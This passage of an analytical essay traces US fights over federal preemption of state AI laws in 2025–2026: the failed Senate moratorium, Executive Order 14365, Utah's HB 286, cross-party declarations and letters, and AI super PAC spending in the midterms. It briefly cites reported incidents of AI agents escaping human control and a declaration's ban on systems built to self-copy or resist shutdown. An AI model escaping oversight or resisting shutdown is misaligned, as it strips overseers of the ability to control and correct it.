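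The $600 billion consists of $39 billion in savings from cheaper government contracts and $561 billion in extra tax revenue. For the savings, Wagener assumed that a single rulebook would raise AI use at professional services firms by 20 percent. CCIA found in its own research that AI tools make the workers who use them 15 percent more productive, so he estimated that the firms would become 3 percent more productive. He counted 3 percent of the $1.3 trillion the government would spend on such firms over a decade as savings. For the tax revenue, he started from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, and counted 17.3 percent of the added output, the usual federal share, as revenue.

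Nearly all of the estimate therefore depends on crediting preemption with all the growth that Penn Wharton expects from AI. That is correct only if state laws would otherwise delay all of that growth until after 2035. Wagener argued that they would delay most of it, but he did not measure how much any existing state law had slowed the use of AI. If state laws deprived the country of a tenth of AI's benefit, the same method would yield about $56 billion in revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also notes that the savings rest on CCIA's own assumptions.

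The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* makes two of the opponents' counterarguments: compliance costs are trivial for trillion-dollar companies, and China has kept catching up even though it regulates AI nationally more than the United States does. The first argument does little to address the costs to startups. A harder objection for the moratorium's supporters to answer was that they weren't offering a national rulebook, since they wanted to suspend state rules first and write federal ones later.

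### Ten organizations, ten reasons

In June the Commerce Committee's Democrats collected statements from opponents under the title *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. None of the organizations said what concession would end its opposition, but most of the statements imply one.

| Who | Objection | What might have met it |
|---|---|---|
| National Conference of State Legislatures | Congress was overreaching into state powers and putting children and broadband projects at risk | Leaving state law alone |
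| Data & Society, a research institute | States could not act against discriminatory software in public programs, rent-setting algorithms or fake intimate images | Exemptions for civil rights, housing and image laws |
| Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank | Laws against AI-made pornography, including of children, would fall in red and blue states | An exemption for those laws |
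| National Fair Housing Alliance | Consumers would become subjects of experiments with no recourse | A federal remedy for people whom AI harms |
| Consumer Federation of America | It was a gift to Big Tech | Probably nothing |
| Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group | Victims of deepfakes and fraud would lose protection, and states could not respond to new risks | Exemptions that states could extend |
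| Teamsters union | It favored a select few over workers | Protections for workers |
| Just Security, a law and policy journal | Congress had not regulated AI, and states had filled the gap | A federal law |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Ten years was too long for such a fast-moving technology, with no federal plan | A federal standard |
| Public Citizen, a consumer group | States would have to choose between protecting residents and getting broadband | Dropping the funding condition, at least in part |

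Of these opponents of the moratorium, only Amodei based his argument on how powerful AI might soon become. Encode AI, which had campaigned for SB 1047 as Encode Justice, cited deepfakes and fraud. The alliance is a nearly pure case of what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same outcome for different reasons. The breadth of the ban was a large part of why they came together.

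State Republicans had other reasons for opposing the moratorium. On 27 June seventeen Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, praised the rest of the bill and Trump's aim of American dominance in AI, but asked Congress to remove the moratorium because it would override laws such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that she wanted Texas to stay a "light touch" state. She objected that the moratorium would undo child-protection measures Texas had just passed, and that the legislature would not meet again for two years. Someone with her views on regulation could easily have supported the moratorium if it had spared those measures.

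Anthropic was unusual among the big AI developers in opposing the provision. The company lobbied against it and published Amodei's objections, and the White House was reportedly annoyed, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

### The broadband condition

Tying the moratorium to broadband money got it past the Byrd Rule at first but gave rural Republicans a reason to worry. The federal broadband program, BEAD, had about $42 billion to distribute. Cruz first proposed to exclude states that regulated AI from that fund, then narrowed the penalty to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). He also began calling the moratorium "voluntary" and a "temporary pause". Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that he and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat,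 disagreed over what the new text did, with $40 billion at stake.

Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, sided with Cantwell, concluding that a court would most likely read the text as putting all $42.45 billion at risk (LawAI, 2025). In the conservative Daily Signal, Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025) likewise warned that the Commerce Department could take back money it had already promised to states. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd Rule, had approved the revised version but told Cruz on 26 June that it might break the rules after all, according to the Center for American Progress (2025). New text followed the next day.

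### A deal that lasted about a day

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been the most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise. The moratorium would last five years instead of ten, and it would spare state laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image or voice. The last exemption mattered in Nashville, since Tennessee's ELVIS Act restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent. But a law would keep its exemption only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn said she was pleased with the changes, in a statement that PYMNTS quoted. She also thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act through Cruz's committee, according to Politico's reporting as relayed in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

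Shortly before ten that night, Arnold and Bullock (2025) explained in *The AI Moratorium* why the condition probably undid the exemptions. The ELVIS Act deals almost entirely with AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, which a court could well find disproportionate. A comma separates the condition from the list of exempt laws, which suggests that the condition applies to every law on the list, not just the last. They also expected that companies could sue states directly. Even if the senators' reading was right, Tennessee would have had to defend its law in court.

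The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* rejects this reading and predicts the opposite problem, that states would stretch the exemption for general laws to cover laws that really regulated AI. The wording was loose enough for either to happen. Blackburn had the most to lose from this ambiguity, since she had given up her opposition in return for protection that now depended on how a judge interpreted it.

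By Monday, groups across the alliance had come out against the deal. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collects their reactions. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, considered five years under the new text worse in one respect than ten under the old, because the condition applied even to common law, the judge-made rules people use to sue over negligence or fraud. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the senators had not consulted it. A coalition of more than 130 organizations, like Arnold and Bullock, argued that laws written to deal with AI burden AI by design.

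Right-wing populists were lobbying Blackburn at the same time, according to Nguyen's hour-by-hour account. At eight in the morning, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with good connections in Trump's White House, called Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist who hosts *War Room*, to ask for the first hour of that day's show. Davis later claimed that 3,000 listeners had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon phoned Blackburn and promised that his audience would support her if she dropped the deal. Around six in the evening he announced on air that she had, and two hours later she confirmed it. She said in a statement, quoted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), that the text could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision.

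Davis had also urged White House officials to keep Trump quiet. Trump had told Cruz that the compromise was a "terrific agreement", and lobbyists expected him to say so publicly at about 1 a.m., which would have made it easier for wavering Republicans to support it, but he said nothing. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the moratorium. Cruz voted with the majority, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

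People who followed the fight disagree about what defeated the moratorium. Republican staff members and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, agreed. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Transformer gives much of the credit to Arnold and Bullock's analysis, which advocacy groups passed to Senate leaders on Monday, and to campaigning by safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Center for American Progress blames Cruz's drafting and the convoluted procedure. These explanations are compatible. Blackburn had accepted a moratorium on Sunday and objected to its wording on Monday, so the flaw in the text probably gave her the reason to abandon it, and Bannon made doing so safer.

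### Why opposing was easier, and how close the alliance came to splitting

The vote was closer than the final count suggests. If all 47 Democrats and independents voted to delete the provision, its opponents needed four Republicans. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky were already against it. Blackburn brought the total to 50, a tie on which the amendment would have failed, and Susan Collins of Maine brought it to 51. Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, other Republicans had no reason to go on record for it. Cruz insisted that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it, and the lobbyists counting votes on Monday morning thought so too.

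The moratorium's supporters had to agree on a text, while its opponents only had to agree on removing it. Each change that met one requirement caused trouble elsewhere. The broadband condition satisfied the Byrd Rule but alarmed rural states. Exemptions for children and musicians won Blackburn's support, but she withdrew it over a burden test that limited those exemptions for the sake of AI companies. In the AI Now Institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, Amba Kak expected the opponents to find it harder to agree on what they did want, and they ran into that difficulty when they began drafting joint demands.

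The compromise drew a senator away from the alliance, but none of the organizations visibly left. Songwriters and child-safety groups rejected it along with everyone else, although it named their causes. They gave up little by doing so, because its exemptions were so doubtful. An exemption without the burden test would have been harder to refuse, and some of those groups might then have cared much less about what happened to everyone else's laws.

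The alliance could most easily have done without its safety advocates. Transformer argues that a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047, aimed at extreme risks, would probably have passed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about such risks himself, concluded in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that safety advocates had essentially nothing to do with the defeat. Transformer's claim is untested because nobody put a narrow moratorium to a vote. But it fits what alliance members said at the time, since almost all of them cited harms other than extreme risks.

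### The second attempt, in the defense bill

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Cruz tried to add preemption to the annual defense act. Supporters included Trump and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (S&P Global, 2025), and CCIA published its $600 billion estimate during this push.

In June the Republican governors could ask Congress to remove one provision and present the request as help for the president's bill. By November Trump had publicly endorsed preemption, so Republicans who opposed it were opposing him. Sanders, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida still did, as Bloomberg Government's *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules* reported. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies blamed David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, for a policy he thought Trump's own voters disliked, in Weigel (2025), *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward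 an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Democrats also remained opposed, and Doris Matsui of California and other House members wrote to the leaders of both chambers against the plan in a letter dated 26 November (Matsui, 2025).

Scalise gave up in early December, conceding that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the result to an alliance stretching from Bannon to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders that held firm because Republicans had again offered no serious federal rule in exchange. Republican dissent may not have been the only cause, since a defense bill normally needs some Democratic votes in the Senate. The defeat also shifted the industry's position. Nathan Leamer, who runs an organization financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, endorsed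 a federal framework that Transformer thought the industry would have found far too broad six months earlier.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump then acted without Congress. He signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* explains that a president cannot override state laws by himself, so the order tells federal agencies to put pressure on the states in other ways:

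- The attorney general sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department identifies states with "onerous" AI laws and makes them ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission issues guidance on using its rules against deceptive practices to target state laws that make AI alter truthful output.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure rule for AI developers.
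- White House advisers draft a federal law to replace conflicting state ones, while leaving alone state laws on child safety, AI infrastructure and states' own use of AI.

The threat to broadband funding hit Trump's own supporters hardest. *Friendly Fire*, an opinion essay about a leaked draft of the order, reports that the program gives Alaska $1,387 per resident and West Virginia, Wyoming, Montana and Mississippi more than $400 each, while New York and Massachusetts get less than $35. The final order applied only to money left over after states had built their networks, so less money was at risk, but the imbalance between red and blue states is hard to avoid in a program meant for rural areas.

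Other conservatives welcomed a pause. In January 2026 Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, and other organizations sent Congress a joint letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), which argued that inconsistent state rules threatened national security. The letter asked for "targeted" and temporary preemption, which sounds more modest than a ten-year ban on nearly all state AI laws.

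The pressure may have had some effect in Colorado, whose 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination the administration particularly disliked. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The state had already postponed the original law, so it might have weakened it even without the lawsuits.

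### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and a former Google employee, introduced House Bill 286 early in 2026. It covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. These larger companies would have had to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers they punished could have sued them. Companies with popular chatbots that minors were likely to use would also have had to publish child-protection plans. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes these terms, and The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) reports that the bill capped penalties at $1 million.

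A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". Officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks and urged him to drop the bill, but had not suggested changes that would make it acceptable. The bill died in the Senate.

Concern about a patchwork of state laws does not explain this well. On frontier models, HB 286 closely resembled California's SB 53, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, so it would have added little to what California already required of the companies it covered. The main addition was the child-protection plans, and Trump's order had promised that any federal replacement would leave state child-safety laws alone. White House officials may have worried more that if a Republican state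 adopted rules like California's, they could no longer present such rules as a blue-state project, as Sacks did when he said that blue states wanted to insert "woke ideology" into AI models.

Fiefia went on to beat Dan McCay, a sitting Republican state senator, in the June primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. One local primary cannot show that AI decided the result, but defying the White House on AI evidently did not stop him from winning. That month he also joined 203 state lawmakers from 42 states in opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws in a House discussion draft, one of the federal bills that came out of these defeats.

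### The March 2026 framework

On 20 March the White House published its National Policy Framework for AI, asking Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set one "minimally burdensome national standard". Unlike the moratorium, the framework offers other policies in return, including child protection, the first of its seven subjects, and preparing workers for AI. It has no legal force unless Congress acts on it.

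The framework did not reunite Republicans. Cox continued to defend state regulation, and said he would have a problem with companies that sold sexualized chatbots to children in Utah. Two days before the framework's release, Blackburn had published a far more demanding 291-page draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would make developers of high-risk AI owe the public a duty of care, and let private citizens, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general sue them. It would also override state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and most state laws on digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, the kind of law she had defended in 2025. When she left the deal with Cruz, she said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal ones. Her draft keeps to that position, which means the senator who brought down the moratorium was never committed to preserving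 the state laws that safety advocates most wanted to keep.

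## The left-right alliance for AI limits: declarations, letters and campaign money

The allies who defeated the moratorium in July 2025 had to agree only on deleting it. Over the next fourteen months, many of them tried to write down what they wanted instead, producing two broad declarations and two letters with specific requests. Meanwhile, some safety advocates began spending heavily on the 2026 elections, against a rival network funded largely by AI investors.

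### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, tried again in October 2025 with a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably". By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signers included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among the signers in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

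The demand does not define superintelligence. A note above it mentions AI companies' goal of building systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That wording works in a petition but would be hard to enforce, because nobody can measure performance on all cognitive tasks until a system exists, and the signers want to prohibit its development. A law would need an earlier warning sign, such as the computing power used in training, and California's legislators had already found with SB 1047 how much people can disagree about that.

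The organizers also named nobody to judge whether the two conditions have been met. A vote by a national academy, a survey of researchers and a report by an international panel could each count as scientific consensus, and they might disagree. "Public buy-in" could mean a favorable opinion poll or an act of Congress. The organizers' own polling found 64 percent support for the statement and 5 percent for the status quo, according to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*. But nobody said how far opinion would have to move before the ban could end.

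Naming a judge would probably have reduced the number of signatures. Signers on the left would have had trouble trusting a federal agency run by Trump's appointees, and Bannon's followers would have had trouble trusting an international panel. The organizers said they wanted to create common knowledge that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, which did not require deciding who would enforce a ban.

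### Thirty-three principles

In March 2026 a broader group published a longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Hardin, who announced it for the Future of Life Institute in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), described the groups behind it as faith organizations, conservative media voices, labor unions, progressive advocates and AI thinkers. The best-known signers are Yoshua Bengio, Bannon, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. By late November another 904 people and 313 organizations had also signed.

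The 33 principles cover human control, concentrated power, childhood and family, liberty, and company liability, and almost every member of the alliance can find its own cause in them. Religious conservatives get a defense of family and faith communities and a refusal of legal personhood for AI. Progressives get opposition to monopolies and a promise that AI's benefits will be "shared broadly". Safety advocates get the ban on superintelligence, with its two conditions unchanged, and some of the most concrete wording, such as a prohibition on designing AI systems to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

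The declaration leaves many other terms open. "Powerful" systems need an off-switch and "highly autonomous" ones need independent review before development, but it sets no threshold for either category. Sharing the benefits broadly could mean higher taxes or just cheaper products. The declaration also does not cover whether federal law should override state law, the question that had brought the alliance together.

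Some principles also conflict in practice. The signers want to protect children from chatbots that foster emotional attachment, and they want people to have power over their personal data. But a company that must keep children away from a product may have to check the age of every adult who uses it, often by collecting identity documents.

The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute supported "the spirit" of the declaration but added its own statement listing eight policies, including stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research. The institute also warned against accepting that AI adoption is inevitable. The declaration's 33 principles require democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work but do not mention bargaining rights, which organized labor most wanted.

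### The Humans First letter

In May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's allies sent him a much more specific request, first reported in Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). In a letter organized by Humans First, a new advocacy group, they asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before companies deploy them. They compared this to the controls on nuclear materials and the certification of aircraft, in passages quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026).

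Government approval goes further than SB 1047, under which developers certified their own compliance. The letter also calls for the federal government to make the decision, while neither declaration had specified who should. According to Axios, the prevailing view in the White House was that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light, and even officials who favored testing had backed away from approval. Google, Microsoft and xAI had by then agreed to give the government early access to their models under a voluntary arrangement.

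Bannon signed the letter, as did Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organizer who chairs Humans First, and dozens of pastors and local activists. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies. The safety camp's central demand reached Trump in a letter that attacked "unelected elites" and praised his leadership. Many progressives could have accepted the demand, but few would have signed a letter praising Trump.

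### Why some progressives distrust their partners

Humans First recruits from both the left and the right. One of its founding organizers, Joe Allen, spent five years as a correspondent for Bannon's show, while its Left Coalition Director, Alexander McCoy, says he has made "weird bedfellows" in the campaign. Spitfire News, an independent newsletter, reported that at the group's March 2026 town hall in Manhattan, all three organizers who spoke had backgrounds in left-wing organizing and the audience seemed to lean liberal. The writer was glad about the meeting but uneasy about the partnership.

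Her example is the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make online platforms responsible for protecting minors from certain harms. Members of both parties support that goal but disagree about what harms a child, which is Sunstein's case of people who agree on a principle but not on how it applies. According to Spitfire News, Marsha Blackburn, the bill's Republican co-sponsor, heavily implied that its real purpose was to stop children becoming transgender by limiting what they could read about LGBTQ people online. Many of the Democrats whose votes she needed would say that information helps the children who look for it. The officials who enforce the law would settle the disagreement. The writer argues that Republican sponsors need Democratic votes to pass such bills, but that the left rarely gets a say in how they are carried out. Federal laws passed now would take effect under Trump, and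 governors like Ron DeSantis might enforce state laws.

Humans First was also backing a Florida bill, proposed by DeSantis, to stop children from opening accounts with chatbot companions without a parent's permission. Opponents feared that companies would have to collect identity documents from everyone to comply. Nearly everyone at the Manhattan meeting raised a hand when asked whether they worried about mass surveillance, yet the organizers barely mentioned the Florida bill.

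The same objection has less force against safety tests for frontier models, because officials have little room to wage a culture war through a test of whether a model can help design a bioweapon. Requiring approval is riskier because an official who can withhold a license can do so for reasons other than safety, and the administration had already accused blue states of writing "woke ideology" into AI. It is therefore safer for a progressive to join Bannon in supporting mandatory testing by independent experts than in supporting a federal power to license models.

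Progressives also had doubts about the safety advocates. The Center for AI Safety helped start Humans First, which has since become independent. Critics had long suspected such groups, despite their denials, of being a "smokescreen" for big AI companies, which could use talk of extinction to win rules that suited them.

By September 2026, both Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon were calling for more oversight of AI (Hale 2026, *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*). But the next month, Humans First published a detailed platform called "America First AI Policy", whose proposals included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Many on the left would probably support the export controls but oppose the visa restrictions.

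### A narrower text

A letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), is the best evidence on whether a narrower text could hold the alliance together. Twenty organizations signed it, calling for binding government safety standards for advanced AI and mandatory independent audits. They also asked Congress to preserve states' right to set stricter rules, an arrangement known as floor preemption.

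The signers ranged from Public Citizen and Common Cause to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They endorsed a claim that the most advanced AI systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", which few of the moratorium's opponents had made in 2025. The signers mentioned the summer's incidents in which AI agents escaped human control, and these help explain the change. Common Sense Media signed even though the letter lists rules for children's chatbots among "other important measures" rather than its minimum demands. In this case, some groups with causes of their own backed a safety rule, which Leicht had doubted they would do.

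The letter also partly addresses the progressive objection to right-wing partners. If Congress sets only minimum standards, Democratic states can protect their residents when federal officials enforce the law badly, and Republican states can keep their own child-safety laws.

But only twenty organizations signed this letter, far fewer than the 313 behind the declaration. Humans First did not sign, and neither did any union. Nobody has published a list of the groups that were asked, so some may be absent for reasons unrelated to the text. Three organizations whose people had signed the Humans First letter (the Alliance for Secure AI, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute) also signed this one, which does not include a government approval requirement. Some of the conservative wing could evidently accept less than it had asked for in May. This letter does not define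 "advanced AI" either, so it left open which companies the rules would cover.

### Who paid for the campaigns

While the advocacy groups collected signatures, two networks of super PACs prepared for the midterms. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, and Public First launched a few months later to oppose it. Each works with both parties. Leading the Future has a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic one, Think Big. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First. A third group, the Guardrails Alliance, followed in June 2026.

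| Network | What it wants | Known donors or founder | Reported spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state AI laws | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about $25 million each | At least $54 million |
| Public First | Stricter safeguards | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, $1 million, and other safety advocates | More than $63 million |
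| Guardrails Alliance | Stricter rules, and the defeat of candidates the industry backs | Founded by Shaunna Thomas | More than $1 million against two candidates |

The totals for the first two networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White that found only $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the gap is probably money spent outside congressional races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Republican candidate for governor of Florida.

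*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit tied to Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections. The condition limits how that gift is used, but money for a group's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

These sources of money divide the people who want AI limits. Humans First asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from "Big AI", a list of eleven companies and their large investors that includes both Anthropic and OpenAI. Public First depends on people from one of those companies. One of Public First's PACs spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina survive a primary challenge from Nida Allam, a progressive, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026). The Guardrails Alliance instead spent $300,000 supporting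 a challenger, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who unseated Representative Jimmy Gomez in California, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

### The New York 12th district primary

The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge analyzed federal records and found a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, which was still more than two-fifths of everything the two networks had spent on primaries.

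Some of the attack ads had little to do with AI regulation and instead accused Bores, a former data scientist at Palantir, of profiting from the company's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which buys its surveillance tools. Bores said he had quit because of that work. According to Spitfire News, one of Palantir's co-founders was helping to pay for the ads. The accusation suited Manhattan, where Democrats were more likely to turn against a man linked to deportations than against the author of an AI safety law.

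Bores lost the June primary, finishing second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten a prominent supporter of AI regulation, and other legislators may have taken note. But the winner held similar views, and the RAISE Act was already law. Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one and still lost, so money did not decide the race for that side either. One race can't show whether Bores would have won without the ads against him.

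After the primary, OpenAI employees heavily criticized Brockman, and he dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, said in October that he would not give again. Both networks then largely withdrew from competitive races, and Sledge found before the election that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Bores later signed the September letter to Senate leaders.

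### What the November results can show

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They held at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, and they flipped six governorships, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The result gave House Democrats reason to reopen the federal AI bill they had been negotiating.

Leading the Future's largest bet in a competitive general election was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on her in the final weeks. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, she lost with 46.5 percent of the vote in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The super PACs probably spent the money because the seat was already in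 danger, so her defeat doesn't show that AI money hurt her.

Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed were elected, as were 10 of Public First's 17. Such figures depend mostly on which races a group enters. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, claimed victory in about 92 percent of its races. But White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats. According to White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. That count combines the two industries, though, and crypto supplied most of the money.

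Comparing candidates from the same party is a better test. In a Fortune tally that Stan cited, most Republicans in the closest races lost, whether Leading the Future or Public First backed them. If voters had chosen mainly on AI regulation, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better. The national swing toward Democrats explains both sets of losses more simply, and even Elon Musk's $224 million did not hold Texas for the Republicans.

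AI was still relevant to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. But the first question combined AI and data centers, which people may dislike for different reasons. Someone angry about a nearby data center may have no view on whether the government should audit frontier models. Voters also opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those results are stronger evidence than an exit poll because people were voting directly on data centers, but they provide little evidence of support for the safety advocates' program.

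Campaign money is most likely to matter in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. Foushee's win was narrow, so Public First may have made the difference. Two authors of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, also won House seats with its help, though Rutinel could have won on the Democratic swing alone.

Leading the Future's money did not reliably buy loyalty. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida, who won and then supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. But a network that mainly wants to stop laws may need access to only a modest number of legislators. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The Democrats have 56, so even if they all agree on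 a bill they will need at least four Republicans, and Trump could still veto it. In November, House Democrats and Republicans formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran.

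## The House deal: federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws

Blackburn's March draft offered federal duties in return for preemption, and two writers had already proposed a smaller version of that exchange. A few months after the Senate deleted the moratorium, Dean Ball, the analyst who had opposed SB 1047, suggested that Congress write SB 53 into federal law and override some other state AI laws in return. A week later Anton Leicht endorsed the idea in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, but he thought Ball's version offered safety advocates too little. SB 53 was already law and seemed in little danger, so they would gain almost nothing from a federal copy. Leicht expected them to insist on at least hands-off testing of models before release, or light regulation of the biggest developers as companies.

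### The case for dealing early

Leicht wanted narrow safety rules and broader preemption that covered frontier safety and a few other subjects on which state laws seemed likely to conflict. He warned that accelerationists would lose interest if safety advocates added clauses on bias or jobs to please their allies.

Leicht was in a hurry because he expected public attention to push both camps aside. He thought growing unease about AI would center on jobs and children, and that politicians would write laws about those subjects. The unease would still help safety advocates against accelerationists, since people who dislike a technology tend to favor rules for it, and an advocate who considered only that contest would have good reason to wait. But advocates would be gaining influence in a much smaller debate about the most capable models.

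His other reason was money. He imagined Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, phoning congressional offices to remind them of its budget and give them a list of safety groups to avoid. Voters care about children, so an office could hardly stop talking to child-safety groups, but it would lose little by dropping a group that talks about catastrophic risk. Child-safety groups might then stop inviting safety advocates to their meetings, for fear of becoming targets of the same spending.

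Leicht responded to several of the safety advocates' replies. Some hoped that the 2026 midterms would bring in a friendlier Congress. He answered that the new members would not sit until 3 January 2027, several generations of AI models away, and that a bill with support from only one party would probably fail in the Senate. Others hoped to match the industry's spending, but he doubted that they could protect every legislator who might need it.

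Leicht's answer on loyalty was weaker. Safety advocates who bargained with accelerationists would anger the unions and child-safety groups that had helped them defeat the moratorium, even if the deal fell through. He proposed keeping the talks quiet. Groups with few allies to lose would make the first approach, and the others would object mildly in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the deal. He thought accelerationists had accepted SB 53 in much this way. But a bill's text eventually becomes public, and a union that found its state's law among those overridden would want to know who had agreed to that.

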